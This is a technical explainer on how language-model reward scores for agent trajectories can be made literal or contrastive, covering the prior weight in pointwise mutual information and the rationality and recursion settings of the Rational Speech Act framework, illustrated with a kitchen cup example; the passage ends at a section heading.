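# How strongly to contrast an instruction with its alternatives when scoring an agent's trajectory

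## How does a literal score for a trajectory differ from a contrastive one?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a number, the reward, for what it does. Over many attempts, the agent comes to do more of what earned high rewards. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A household robot or a program that operates a phone has no such score, so researchers increasingly get the reward from a pretrained language model or vision-language model (one that learned from images or video together with text). The model receives a record of what the agent did, called the trajectory τ, and a sentence stating the agent's task, called the instruction g. It returns a number for how well the two match.

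People use the score in different ways. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds a robot reward model from more than a million trajectories and uses it to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, pick good demonstrations out of a mixed collection, and flag failed attempts. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) uses a similar score to choose the robot's actions as it runs. A learned simulator predicts the video that each candidate action sequence would produce, a vision-language model scores the predicted progress towards the instruction, and the robot carries out the top-ranked candidate. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while training usually depends on the gaps between them as well.

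A literal score measures whether the instruction fits the trajectory, while a contrastive score measures whether some other instruction would have fitted it better. The two scores can favour different behaviour, and a designer can choose a reward anywhere between them.

### Scores that look at one instruction

A literal score measures how well g fits τ and doesn't depend on the other instructions the user might have given. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an early version. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, turns the task description and an image of the current state into two vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them.

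*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) prompts a video model with the statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction. The reward is the log-probability that the model's next word is "True". On 150 successful episodes, the reward averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. When the score was used to weight demonstrations in training, the resulting policy beat ordinary imitation on all six real-world tasks tested, including cube-lifting, where it scored 10 out of 10 against 7. So a literal score can be a serviceable reward. However, the comparison with other tasks' instructions is an easy one, because those instructions were presumably false of the video. It doesn't show how the score treats two instructions that are both true.

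Designers can make a literal score stricter without making it contrastive. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a trajectory had succeeded, so the researchers counted a trajectory as successful only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. The threshold raises the certainty required that the instruction fits, but it cannot separate two trajectories when the model is certain that both fit. To detect success, Chen and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". This score is also literal because it compares two answers about one instruction.

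In practice, literal scores are noisy because they can change with an instruction's wording even when its meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept robot trajectories fixed and paraphrased the instructions. When the paraphrase turned a description of an action into a description of its end state, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same trajectory both a failing and a passing score in 61% of cases. RoboReward-4B, a small model trained specifically on robot rewards, did so in 9%. This noise also affects any comparison between instructions, because a gap between two scores may come from the wording alone.

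### Scores that compare instructions

A contrastive score, also called a pragmatic score, measures how much better g fits τ than the alternatives do. The alternatives are the other instructions the user could have given, and K is the total number of instructions, including g.

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on a contrastive score. They used CLIP to measure how well the agent's current view matched each goal in a list, applied a softmax to turn the matches into shares that sum to one, and gave a reward of 1 when the assigned goal's share passed a threshold. An agent told to open the calculator therefore gets no reward for a screen that looks much more like Gmail. Agents trained on this reward alone also improved on the true reward, and within the training budget the team never saw the true reward drop while the CLIP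 reward kept rising.

In the phone tasks, however, the goals exclude one another, because a screen showing the calculator is not showing Gmail. When goals are nested, several instructions can be true of the same trajectory. Suppose a model gives every true instruction the same match and every false one a negligible match. The only true instruction on a list then has a share of nearly 1. Its share falls to 1/2 when a second instruction is also true and to 1/3 when a third is, although it fits the trajectory as well as before.

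A model trained on comparisons can still produce a literal score. Liang and colleagues gave their model pairs of videos from different tasks with only one of the two instructions, and set the target progress of the mismatched video to zero. The trained model still computes its reward from one video and one instruction. It learned from those pairs to give no reward for correct behaviour on the wrong task, which a literal score should do anyway.

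Some contrastive scores replace the list of alternatives with a prior probability. The prior of an instruction, p(g), is how likely the user is to give it before anyone has seen the trajectory. The prior of a trajectory, p(τ), is how likely the agent is to behave that way before anyone has heard the instruction. Pointwise mutual information, a standard measure from information theory, subtracts the logarithm of one of these priors, so an instruction that would suit almost any trajectory gets little credit for suiting this one.

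### What the speaker left unsaid

The reason for comparing instructions comes from H. P. Grice, a philosopher of language who studied how people mean more than they say. A cooperative speaker who wanted something more specific would have asked for it, so a listener can take a vague request as evidence that the speaker didn't.

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, lays out the steps for interpreting the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". The speaker chose "some" over "all", which would have been relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that "all" was true would have used it, and this speaker is well informed about the cookies. Therefore Alex did not eat all of them. Any of these premises can be false, in which case the conclusion no longer follows.

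The Rational Speech Act framework turns this reasoning into arithmetic with three imaginary agents. The literal listener takes an instruction at face value: it rules out the trajectories of which the instruction is false and spreads its belief over the rest in proportion to their priors. The pragmatic speaker has a trajectory in mind and favours instructions that would lead the literal listener to it. The pragmatic listener hears an instruction and works back to the trajectory that would have made the speaker likely to choose it. Leaving out any cost of speaking, the rules are:

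L₀(τ | g) ∝ p(τ) if g is true of τ, and 0 otherwise

S₁(g | τ) ∝ L₀(τ | g)^α

L₁(τ | g) ∝ S₁(g | τ) · p(τ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on each line still need rescaling to sum to one. The exponent α is the speaker's rationality. At α = 1, the speaker chooses each instruction in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would guess the right trajectory from it.

### Three instructions and three trajectories

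In this example, a kitchen has a blue cup, a red cup and a sink. The user can say "pick up a cup", "pick up the red cup" or "put the red cup in the sink". The robot has three possible trajectories, which are equally likely before the user gives an instruction. Each entry below is the probability that the literal listener assigns to a trajectory after hearing an instruction.

| Trajectory | "pick up a cup" | "pick up the red cup" | "put the red cup in the sink" |
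|---|---|---|---|
| τ1: picks up the blue cup | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| τ2: picks up the red cup | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| τ3: picks up the red cup and puts it in the sink | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each row gives the speaker's choices for one trajectory. A speaker who wants τ1 has only one true instruction, so she says "pick up a cup" with probability 1. For τ2 she has two, and she says "pick up a cup", the vaguer one, with probability 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.40. For τ3 all three are true, and the probability drops to 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.18. Dividing these three numbers by their sum, 1.58, gives the pragmatic listener's belief over the three trajectories.

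| For "pick up a cup" | τ1 | τ2 | τ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Speaker's probability of choosing it | 1 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pragmatic listener | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Used as a reward, the literal listener's belief gives all three trajectories the same score. The pragmatic listener's belief gives the robot two and a half times as much reward for lifting the blue cup as for lifting the red one, and five and a half times as much as for lifting the red one and putting it in the sink. The instruction never mentioned blue, and this preference comes entirely from two sentences that the user did not say. For "put the red cup in the sink", the listeners agree because only τ3 is possible. For "pick up the red cup", the pragmatic listener shifts the even split between τ2 and τ3 to 0.69 for τ2 and 0.31 for τ3.

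People reason like this in small laboratory games. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes a game with three faces: one has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. Participants are told "my friend has glasses" and know that the only other possible message was "my friend has a hat". They tend to choose the face with only glasses, by the same reasoning as in the cups example. But the experimenters fixed the list of messages and told everyone what was on it, whereas a user in a kitchen can say anything.

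The equal priors are also an assumption. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar one, giving equal prior probability to each of four gems that a human and a robot might be trying to fetch in a grid world. The model's estimates of the goal, based on the pair's actions and one instruction, correlated at 0.96 with those of human observers. Equal priors are natural in that world, but some trajectories are far easier for a real robot than others, and a prior that reflected this would change both listeners' probabilities.

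### When the inference is right and when it is wrong

Suppose the user can see both cups and treats the red one as special. She would have said "red" if she had wanted it, so the pragmatic listener is right to lean towards blue. But if she is thirsty and any cup will do, a robot that picks up the red cup because it is standing next to it scores 0.25, although it did exactly what she asked. The blue cup would have scored 0.63. A user who says "pick up a cup" also very probably does not want it in the sink, whatever she thinks about colours. The same strength of contrast applies to both distinctions, so it may suit the sink but not the colour.

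Contrast can help in instruction following. Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017), in *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, gave an agent the direction "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects". A literal model passed two objects and kept going until it reached a sofa. The pragmatic version stopped earlier, because a speaker who meant the longer route would more easily have said "go to the sofa". Combining the pragmatic score with the literal one raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points on navigation tasks, by about 2 points on two object-manipulation tasks, and not at all on a third. The main reason for caution in carrying these gains over to a reward is that each of these speakers had one particular outcome to convey, and the thirsty user does not.

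What a user doesn't say can also reveal what they care about. In Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. She didn't say "the expensive flight", so she probably cares about the airline, while her view of price remains uncertain. A model that reasoned this way was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, at predicting preferences than models that treated the words only as descriptions of actions.

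The benefit of a pragmatic reading depends on the kind of sentence. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), it raised the average reward by 0.42 across 1,203 instructions but slightly lowered it for descriptions, which inform the listener about the world without telling it what to do. The listener in that study was learning what to value, not scoring a finished trajectory, so the size of the gain does not transfer. Still, the lower reward for descriptions is a reason not to assume that a more pragmatic reading is better.

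The inference can also fail because the speaker doesn't know enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* gives the example of someone who, when asked whether she knows if all athletes smoke, replies that some do. She most likely means that she does not know about the rest. Similarly, a user calling from the next room may say "a cup" because she has no idea what colours are on the counter. Speakers can also cancel an implied meaning by adding something like "the red one is fine". If a robot hears only "pick up a cup", without such an addition, the instruction could have come from any of these users, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give the unsaid alternatives.

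### The settings

Four settings control that weight:

- Prior weight (λ): the multiplier on the prior term that the score subtracts, from 0 for a literal score to 1 for full pointwise mutual information.
- Rationality (α): how sharply the modelled speaker prefers the most informative instruction.
- Recursion depth (n): how many rounds of speaker and listener reasoning sit on top of the literal listener.
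- Mixing weight (w): the share of the pragmatic score when a designer combines it with the literal one.

Papers use the same letters for different things, so a value copied from one paper can be applied to the wrong setting in another. Degen, like Goodman and Frank, writes α for rationality. Lin and colleagues write β for rationality and use α for the balance between their speaker's two aims, getting the right flight booked now and describing her preferences for later. The λ of Fried and colleagues is a mixing weight and is unrelated to a prior. Baumli and colleagues use β for the threshold for giving the reward and τ for the temperature of the softmax, while Chen and colleagues use β for how sharply their training weights follow the score. The meaning of K also varies, and Jeung and colleagues use it for the number of paraphrases of a single instruction.

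## What does the weight on the prior term change?

The prior weight λ can apply to either of the two priors in pointwise mutual information, the instruction's or the trajectory's. The two choices give the same score at full weight but different scores at lower weights. When an agent has a single instruction, λ affects what it learns only if the designer applies it to the trajectory's prior.

### Two scores that agree only at full weight

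Bayes' rule gives two ways of writing the probability that an instruction and a trajectory occur together:

p(g | τ) · p(τ) = p(τ | g) · p(g)

Dividing by both priors and taking logarithms gives the two forms of pointwise mutual information. A weight on the subtracted term turns them into two scores:

A = log p(g | τ) − λ log p(g)

B = log p(τ | g) − λ log p(τ)

The difference A − B is (1 − λ) · [log p(g) − log p(τ)], which is zero at λ = 1. Computing A requires a model that describes behaviour in words, such as a video captioner, while computing B requires one that turns words into behaviour, such as a policy or a video generator that takes instructions.

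Suppose an agent tries many trajectories for one instruction. In A, log p(g) is the same for all of them, so subtracting any multiple of it shifts every reward equally and leaves the order of the trajectories and the gaps between them unchanged. An agent that receives A once, at the end of each attempt, therefore learns the same behaviour at λ = 0 as at λ = 1. In B, log p(τ) varies between trajectories, so λ changes the gaps and can change which trajectory scores highest.

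The constant in A cancels only if the agent receives the reward once. If the agent receives A at every step, the constant adds up over the episode. Since log p(g) is negative, subtracting it adds a bonus at each step, so a larger λ favours longer episodes.

For a fixed instruction, Bayes' rule also lets us write B in terms of A's measure of fit:

B = log p(g | τ) + (1 − λ) log p(τ) + a constant

At λ = 1, the middle term disappears and B ranks trajectories exactly as A does. When λ is below 1, B adds a bonus for ordinary behaviour, which resembles the term many reinforcement learning systems use to keep an agent close to a reference policy.

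This makes the word "literal" awkward, because with a fixed instruction, A ranks trajectories like full pointwise mutual information even when λ is 0. Since p(g | τ) must sum to one over all instructions, more probability for one leaves less for the others, even without subtracting a prior. The probability of "True" that Chen and colleagues use as a reward doesn't have this constraint, because a model can answer "True" to every instruction on a list.

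### The kitchen at three weights

To apply B to the kitchen example, we need a value of p(τ) for each trajectory. We assume that the user is equally likely to give each of the three instructions and that the robot responds like the literal listener. Averaging the listener's probabilities over the instructions gives 0.11 for picking up the blue cup (τ1), 0.28 for picking up the red cup (τ2) and 0.61 for putting the red cup in the sink (τ3). τ3 is the most likely because all three instructions permit it.

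For "pick up a cup", the literal listener gives each trajectory 1/3. Dividing by p(τ) raised to the power λ, and rescaling so that each row sums to one, gives:

| Prior weight λ | τ1: blue cup | τ2: red cup | τ3: red cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The bottom row matches the pragmatic listener's beliefs from the original example. Mixing the two listeners geometrically with w = λ gives every row. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between the blue cup and the sink is 1.70 × λ, so halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 cuts the blue cup's advantage over the sink from 5.5-fold to 2.3-fold.

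These numbers depend on the choice of p(τ) as much as on λ, so a value of λ means little until the designer has specified which prior it multiplies. If the designer had used the equal priors that the trajectories had before the user spoke, p(τ) would be 1/3 for every trajectory and λ would have no effect. If the designer had taken p(τ) from the robot's habits, and the robot usually grabbed the red cup because it stood nearer, B would give the red cup a lower score for being habitual.

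### Comparing instructions

The prior in A starts to matter when the instruction varies. In relabelling, for example, a designer takes a trajectory the agent has already produced and looks for the instruction that the trajectory carries out best. A failed attempt at one task can then serve as a good example of another.

Suppose users say "pick up a cup" 80% of the time, and "pick up the red cup" and "put the red cup in the sink" 10% of the time each. The robot has put the red cup in the sink. Bayes' rule gives the three instructions probabilities of 0.64, 0.12 and 0.24, respectively. At λ = 0, the popular, vague instruction wins. At λ = 1, dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.8, 1.2 and 2.4, so the sink instruction wins, and the label changes from one to the other at λ ≈ 0.47.

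A threshold that several instructions share raises the same problem. Requiring A to exceed a threshold is the same as requiring log p(g | τ) to exceed that threshold plus λ log p(g). With the frequencies above and λ = 1, the sink instruction passes at one eighth of the probability that "pick up a cup" needs. Whether that is fair depends on why the model gives the two sentences different probabilities. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of visual question answering, shows how poorly a single threshold can work across many questions. On its strictest measure, the model Phi-3-Vision scored 17.7% with no correction, 18.4% with the best single threshold, and 50.0% with a separate threshold for each group of four image–question pairs. Setting the separate thresholds requires knowing which images and questions belong together, so 50.0% is an upper bound that a deployed system could not reach this way.

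The constant can also matter when the agent trains on many instructions at once. If the training code rescales rewards across a mixed batch, a large λ makes every attempt at a rare instruction look better than average, whatever the agent did. Subtracting each instruction's average reward removes this effect.

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li et al., 2026) used A at λ = 1 to train an agent on relabelled trajectories from GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL. A language model wrote a new instruction for each trajectory, based on what the tool calls had achieved. Each action was then credited with the amount by which it increased the instruction's log-probability under a reference model. These credits add up exactly to the pointwise mutual information of the whole trajectory. During training, the agent imitated high-credit actions more strongly.

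In this scheme, the prior enters only the first action's credit, because only that action is measured against the model's state before it had seen anything. Lowering λ would therefore reduce the first action's credit without changing the other raw credits. At λ = 0 that credit would be negative, and since Lyu and colleagues set negative credits to zero, the agent would learn nothing from its first action. So the prior term can shift credit between actions within a trajectory, even though it cancels when a designer scores whole trajectories. The method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 9.5% to 18.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the collected trajectories reached 10.3%. The two methods differ in both instructions and credits, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior term. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a similar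 credit for written reasoning, scoring each step by how far it shifts the likelihood of a target over its prior.

### Correcting for easy goals

A goal can win a comparison because people ask for it often, or because almost any behaviour would satisfy it. The prior p(g) covers only how often people ask. The correction for ease appears in maximum-entropy models of behaviour, which assume that a demonstrator favours trajectories with high reward but keeps some randomness:

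p(τ | g) ∝ exp(total reward of τ under g) / Z_g

The proportionality leaves out the physics of the environment, which is the same for every goal. Z_g, the partition function, adds up the exponentiated reward over all possible trajectories, weighted by that physics. It is large for a goal that many trajectories satisfy. When we infer the goal from a trajectory, log Z_g comes off the score:

log p(g | τ) = total reward − log Z_g + log p(g) + a term that is the same for all goals

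In the kitchen, "pick up a cup" is true of three trajectories, "pick up the red cup" of two and "put the red cup in the sink" of one. If true trajectories earn equal reward and false ones have zero probability, the instructions' partition functions are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Dividing by them gives the literal listener's probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for the sink trajectory. Without this division, all three instructions would fit that trajectory equally well.

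In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) give an example in which leaving out the prior term leads to the wrong behaviour. An agent starts in state 1. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it to state 2 with probability 1/2. Once in state 2, it stays. A demonstrator who wants state 2 keeps trying the second action, but failed tries may keep it in state 1 for most of the discounted time, in which later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.5, state 1 accounts for two thirds of that time. An earlier method, based on forward-backward representations, infers the reward from time spent, so it would infer that state 1 was the goal and imitate the demonstrator by staying there.

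Setting λ = 1 in A removes log p(g) and correctly leaves log Z_g in place. If a designer starts from raw match scores, the formula has no Z_g, and subtracting the full instruction prior does not add it. Computing Z_g directly is hard, so Wantlin and colleagues train a model to predict the goal from trajectories that their agent produced while pursuing known goals. These examples implicitly reflect the difficulty of each goal. For a single fixed goal, log Z_g is constant, so, like log p(g), it does not affect the ranking of trajectories.

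### Scoring in both directions

A designer can also avoid estimating a prior. Substituting Bayes' rule into A gives:

A = (1 − λ) log p(g | τ) + λ log p(τ | g) − λ log p(τ)

When the trajectory is fixed and the instructions vary, the last term is constant and the designer can drop it. What remains is a weighted sum of the fit in each direction. Li and Jurafsky used this weighted mutual information in machine translation. The same substitution works for B:

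B = (1 − λ) log p(τ | g) + λ log p(g | τ) − λ log p(g)

Here the last term is constant when the instruction is fixed, so a designer can use B to rank trajectories for that instruction without estimating p(τ).

Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, ranked household plans in this way at three values of λ. A language model proposed ten plans for each instruction from ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. A plan might be to slice an apple, heat it and put it on a table. With 22 worked examples in the prompt, the model GPT-J ranked the correct plan first for 36.1% of instructions at λ = 0, 47.8% at λ = 0.5 and 34.4% at λ = 1. For each of two models and three prompt sizes, λ = 0.5 beat both other values by roughly 8 to 14 percentage points.

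One of their examples shows the problem the correction addresses. For an instruction to put a martini glass with a fork on it on the table, the model gave a higher log-probability to a plan that ended in the sink (−2.4) than to the correct plan (−4.3). The prompt contained examples that mentioned sinks. When the researchers removed them, the log-probabilities fell to −13.7 for the sink plan and −9.1 for the correct plan, so the correct plan scored higher. The sink examples had raised the prior of sink plans without adding any information about this instruction.

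This is close to the case of a reward, since the instruction is fixed and the behaviour varies. But it measures the choice among ten ready-made plans, while an agent in training can search for any trajectory that scores well. The model had also selected those ten plans by their probability at λ = 0, which screened out strange candidates that might have scored best at full weight. The two directions come from separate prompts, so adding them may help partly by averaging out unrelated errors. For these reasons, I would not take the result as evidence that 0.5 is a good weight for trajectory rewards in general.

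### Why full weight favours rare texts

A is related to an older family of measures called PMI^k, which raise the joint probability of two events to the power k before dividing by both priors. Dividing A by λ doesn't change the order of the instructions, and it shows that, for a fixed trajectory, A gives the same order as PMI^k with k = 1/λ. Ordinary pointwise mutual information has k = 1, and λ = 1/2 corresponds to k = 2.

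The larger k is meant to control a bias towards rare events. Suppose a trajectory raises the probability of a common instruction from a prior of 10% to 90%, and that of an odd instruction from a prior of 0.01% to 1%. The common instruction is by far the better description, but its probability has risen only 9-fold, while the odd one's has risen 100-fold. Full pointwise mutual information is therefore 2.2 for the common instruction and 4.6 for the odd one. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 1.05 and 0, so the common instruction ranks first.

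In relabelling, full weight on the prior term can label ordinary behaviour with peculiar instructions. B has a similar bias, but towards rare trajectories. A movement that almost never happens can receive a high reward if the instruction makes it a hundred times more likely, even though it is still very unlikely under that instruction.

### What the right weight depends on

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, derived a rule for choosing λ in A, which they applied to matching images with captions. The caption plays the part of the instruction and the image that of the trajectory. They assume that the images which go with a given caption are the same in training and in use, while the captions themselves may become more or less common. Bayes' rule then gives the best score as the model's probability of the caption multiplied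 by a correction:

p_train(g | τ) · p_use(g) / p_train(g)

If captions are as common in use as in training, the correction is 1 and λ should be 0. If all captions are equally likely in use, the designer should divide by the whole training prior, so λ should be 1. For cases in between, Lin and colleagues assume that the prior in use is a flattened copy of the training prior, proportional to p_train(g) raised to the power 1 − λ. For example, if one instruction is eight times as common as another in training but only 2.8 times as common in use, λ should be 0.5.

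For a reward, the choice of λ therefore depends on what people ask the agent to do. But the distribution of their requests may not be a flattened version of the web-text prior. A phrase that is rare in web text, such as "put it in the top drawer", may be common in one kitchen. In that case no single λ makes the right correction, and a designer with records of real requests would do better to use the ratio of the two priors directly.

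The rule predicts that the same change in λ should help on some tests and hurt on others, and it did. On ARO-Flickr, the wrong captions are scrambled sentences such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". The prior is very useful here, and a version of the captioning model BLIP that saw only noise picked the right caption 99.1% of the time, where chance is 20%. Moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 reduced BLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%. Where the wrong captions were true of other images, or otherwise plausible, removing the prior helped:

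| Test (BLIP) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Tuned λ | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, choosing captions | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 | 0.855 |
| EqBen, choosing captions | 9.6 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0.992 |
| COCO, top caption correct | 19.7 | 46.2 | 48.0 | 0.819 |
| Flickr30k, top caption correct | 34.6 | 58.7 | 63.6 | 0.719 |
| ImageNet, top label correct | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 0.670 |

However, full weight is not always best when the alternatives are plausible. The wrong captions in SugarCrepe are fluent sentences written by a language model, and λ = 1 did worse than λ = 0 on all three parts of that test. On the part that adds a false detail to the true caption, accuracy was 91.0% at λ = 0, 85.9% at λ = 1 and 97.4% at a tuned value between them. Instructions that a designer generates with a language model would probably resemble these captions more than the scrambled ones.

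Even with the prior correction, this score was less accurate than a separate BLIP component that directly scores how well an image and a caption match. On Flickr30k, that component found the right caption 88.8% of the time, against 63.6% for the tuned A.

A second experiment, with the newer model LLaVA-1.5, shows the cancellation in A. Winoground presents two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the model's score from 36.3 to 44.3 when it chose a caption for each image, but left the score at 37.0 when it chose an image for each caption. On EqBen, the caption score rose from 25.7 to 42.9 and the image score stayed at 42.1. Choosing an image for a given caption corresponds to choosing a trajectory for a given instruction, so adding this correction to a single-task reward would also leave the choice of trajectory unchanged.

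Lin and colleagues also tested BLIP on samples of its own training data, where their rule recommends λ = 0. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy was 37.1% at λ = 0, 71.7% at λ = 1 and 85.7% at λ = 0.733. They suggest that the model may overrate common captions, multiplying its probabilities by an extra factor of p_train(g)^β. The best λ would then be β / (1 + β), even if nothing had changed between training and use. If β were fixed for the model, the best λ would not depend on the number of candidates, but in their tests it ranged from 0.535 with 100 candidates to 0.840 with 2,000. The explanation probably gets the direction of the correction right, but it does not give a single λ to use across tests.

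Later work supports this. *MASS* (2025) computes the pointwise mutual information between an image and each word or word fragment of a caption, then combines the results into one score. It reduced language bias without further training and did better than CLIP and plain likelihood on tests of how words combine. *Bidirectional Likelihood Estimation with Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Text-Video Retrieval* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied a weighted prior correction to video. Before the correction, one caption with a high prior ranked first for 374 of 1,003 videos. The full system, which also scores in both directions, beat earlier systems by an average of 6.4 percentage points at ranking the right match first.

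Ko and colleagues also searched for videos that match a given text, so their corrected score is an instance of B. They found that the uncorrected likelihood often favoured videos of static scenes, because still scenes are easy to predict. If the same holds for rewards, B at λ = 0 would reward a robot for moving as little as the instruction allows, and a moderate λ would offset some of this. Nobody in these studies trained an agent on the score, so we don't know how large the effect on behaviour would be.

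### Estimating the prior

Designers cannot read p(g) or p(τ) directly from a language model, so they have used several substitutes. Lyu and colleagues use the reference model's probability of the instruction with nothing before it. Ko and colleagues block the model from attending to the video while it scores the text, and from attending to the text while it scores the video. Lin and colleagues feed the captioning model images of random noise, adapting an earlier method for text models that uses "N/A" as a content-free input. They also try averaging the caption's probability over many real images, which is closer to the definition of a prior.

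How the prior is estimated can matter more than λ. The Flickr30k result in the table, a rise from 34.6% to 58.7% at full weight, used a prior averaged over the test images. With three noise images instead, full weight lowered accuracy to 27.8%. Tuning λ to 0.427 raised it to 48.5%, well short of the 63.6% reached with the test-image prior. On Winoground, however, three noise images did slightly better than 1,000 images from the training data. Anyone who copies λ from a paper therefore also needs to copy its method of estimating the prior.

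A designer with access only to a chat interface can ask the model for the probabilities in words. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested this on data where human answers supply the true values. In a word-association task, people see a cue such as "shove" and say the first word that comes to mind. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates of pointwise mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true values. Replacing only the estimated priors with the real ones raised it to 0.88. The same replacement raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.65 for labelling the emotions in online comments, and made no difference for judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

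Woodrow and Piech explain the pattern by the ratio of the variance of the log prior to the variance of the log conditional probability. This ratio was 3.86 for word association, 2.69 for emotions and 0.07 for contradiction. Weighting the log prior by λ multiplies the ratio by λ², so the two terms would have equal variance in the word-association data at λ ≈ 0.51. When an agent has one fixed instruction, the ratio for A is zero, so the ranking doesn't depend on how well p(g) is estimated.

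For B, an error in the estimate of log p(τ) enters the reward multiplied by λ. Some of it may cancel in the subtraction, because a model that assigns too much probability to smooth, familiar movements is likely to do so both with and without the instruction. The remaining error is a problem in training, since the agent will seek out trajectories whose prior the model underestimates. If the estimate of p(τ) is too low by a factor of ten, the reward rises by 2.30 × λ, which is more than the 1.70 × λ gap between the blue cup and the sink in the kitchen. A smaller λ shrinks this error relative to the literal fit, but it shrinks the useful contrast by the same factor, so only a better estimate of the prior can improve the balance between error and contrast.

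## What do the rationality parameter and recursion depth change?

The rationality α and the recursion depth n change a model of the speaker, whereas the prior weight λ multiplies a term that the designer has to estimate. A trajectory loses reward when the modeled speaker would probably have described it in other words. In the kitchen example, raising either α or n strengthens the contrast. However, setting α to 0 does not give a literal score, and when α is below 1, raising n can make the score less informative.

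### The recursion

Let C(g) be the cost of giving an instruction, such as the effort of saying a longer sentence. The recursion starts from the literal listener L₀, and each round n has two steps:

Sₙ(g | τ) ∝ exp(α · [log Lₙ₋₁(τ | g) − C(g)])

Lₙ(τ | g) ∝ Sₙ(g | τ) · p(τ)

With n = 1 and no costs, these are the speaker and listener rules behind the original kitchen example. In later rounds, the speaker addresses the previous pragmatic listener instead of the literal one. The depth is the number of times we do both steps, so depth 0 is the literal listener. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) point out in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that many models stop after one or two rounds.

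Without costs, the logarithm of the first speaker's rule separates the fit from the contrast:

log S₁(g | τ) = α log L₀(τ | g) − log Σ L₀(τ | g′)^α

The sum runs over all K instructions, including g. The prior weight changes only the subtracted term, but α changes both terms and also affects which alternatives matter. When α is near 0, every true instruction adds about 1 to the sum, so the subtracted term depends on how many instructions are true. When α is large, the subtracted term depends almost entirely on the best-fitting instruction.

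### Rationality in the kitchen

For "pick up a cup", with equal priors, no costs and one round, the pragmatic listener's beliefs are:

| Rationality α | τ1: blue cup | τ2: red cup | τ3: red cup in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The speaker's probability of saying "pick up a cup" is 1 for the blue cup at every α. For the red cup it is 1 / (1 + 1.5^α), because the literal listener is 1.5 times as likely to guess right after hearing "pick up the red cup" instead. For the sink it is 1 / (1 + 1.5^α + 3^α).

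The blue cup's advantage over the sink is 3-fold near α = 0, 5.5-fold at α = 1 and 87-fold at α = 4. If the designer uses the logarithm of the belief as the reward, the gap between their rewards keeps growing by about 1.1 for each further unit of α. If the designer uses the belief itself, the reward for the blue cup can't exceed 1, but the rewards for the other two trajectories shrink towards zero as α rises.

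Costs can weaken the contrast with some alternatives more than others. Suppose each of the two longer instructions has a cost of log 2, or 0.69. At α = 1 the beliefs become 0.53 for the blue cup, 0.30 for the red cup and 0.16 for the sink. At α = 4 they become 0.52, 0.40 and 0.08, so the red cup is now almost as likely as the blue one, while the sink is still much less likely. Saying "red" improves the listener's chances by a factor of 1.5, which is too little to offset the cost, equivalent to a factor of 2, so a highly rational speaker usually leaves it out. Mentioning the sink improves them by a factor of 3, which outweighs the cost. For the thirsty user, who doesn't care about the colour but doesn't want the cup in the sink, this is closer to the right reading than any value of α gives without costs.

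People seem to take such costs into account. Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, taught participants an artificial language in which the words for two features were longer than the rest. When the long word was three letters longer than the others, instead of one, listeners who heard a short, ambiguous word were more likely to choose the object that the long word would have identified. The difference from a group whose words were all the same length was in the same direction but not significant.

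### Why zero rationality is not literal

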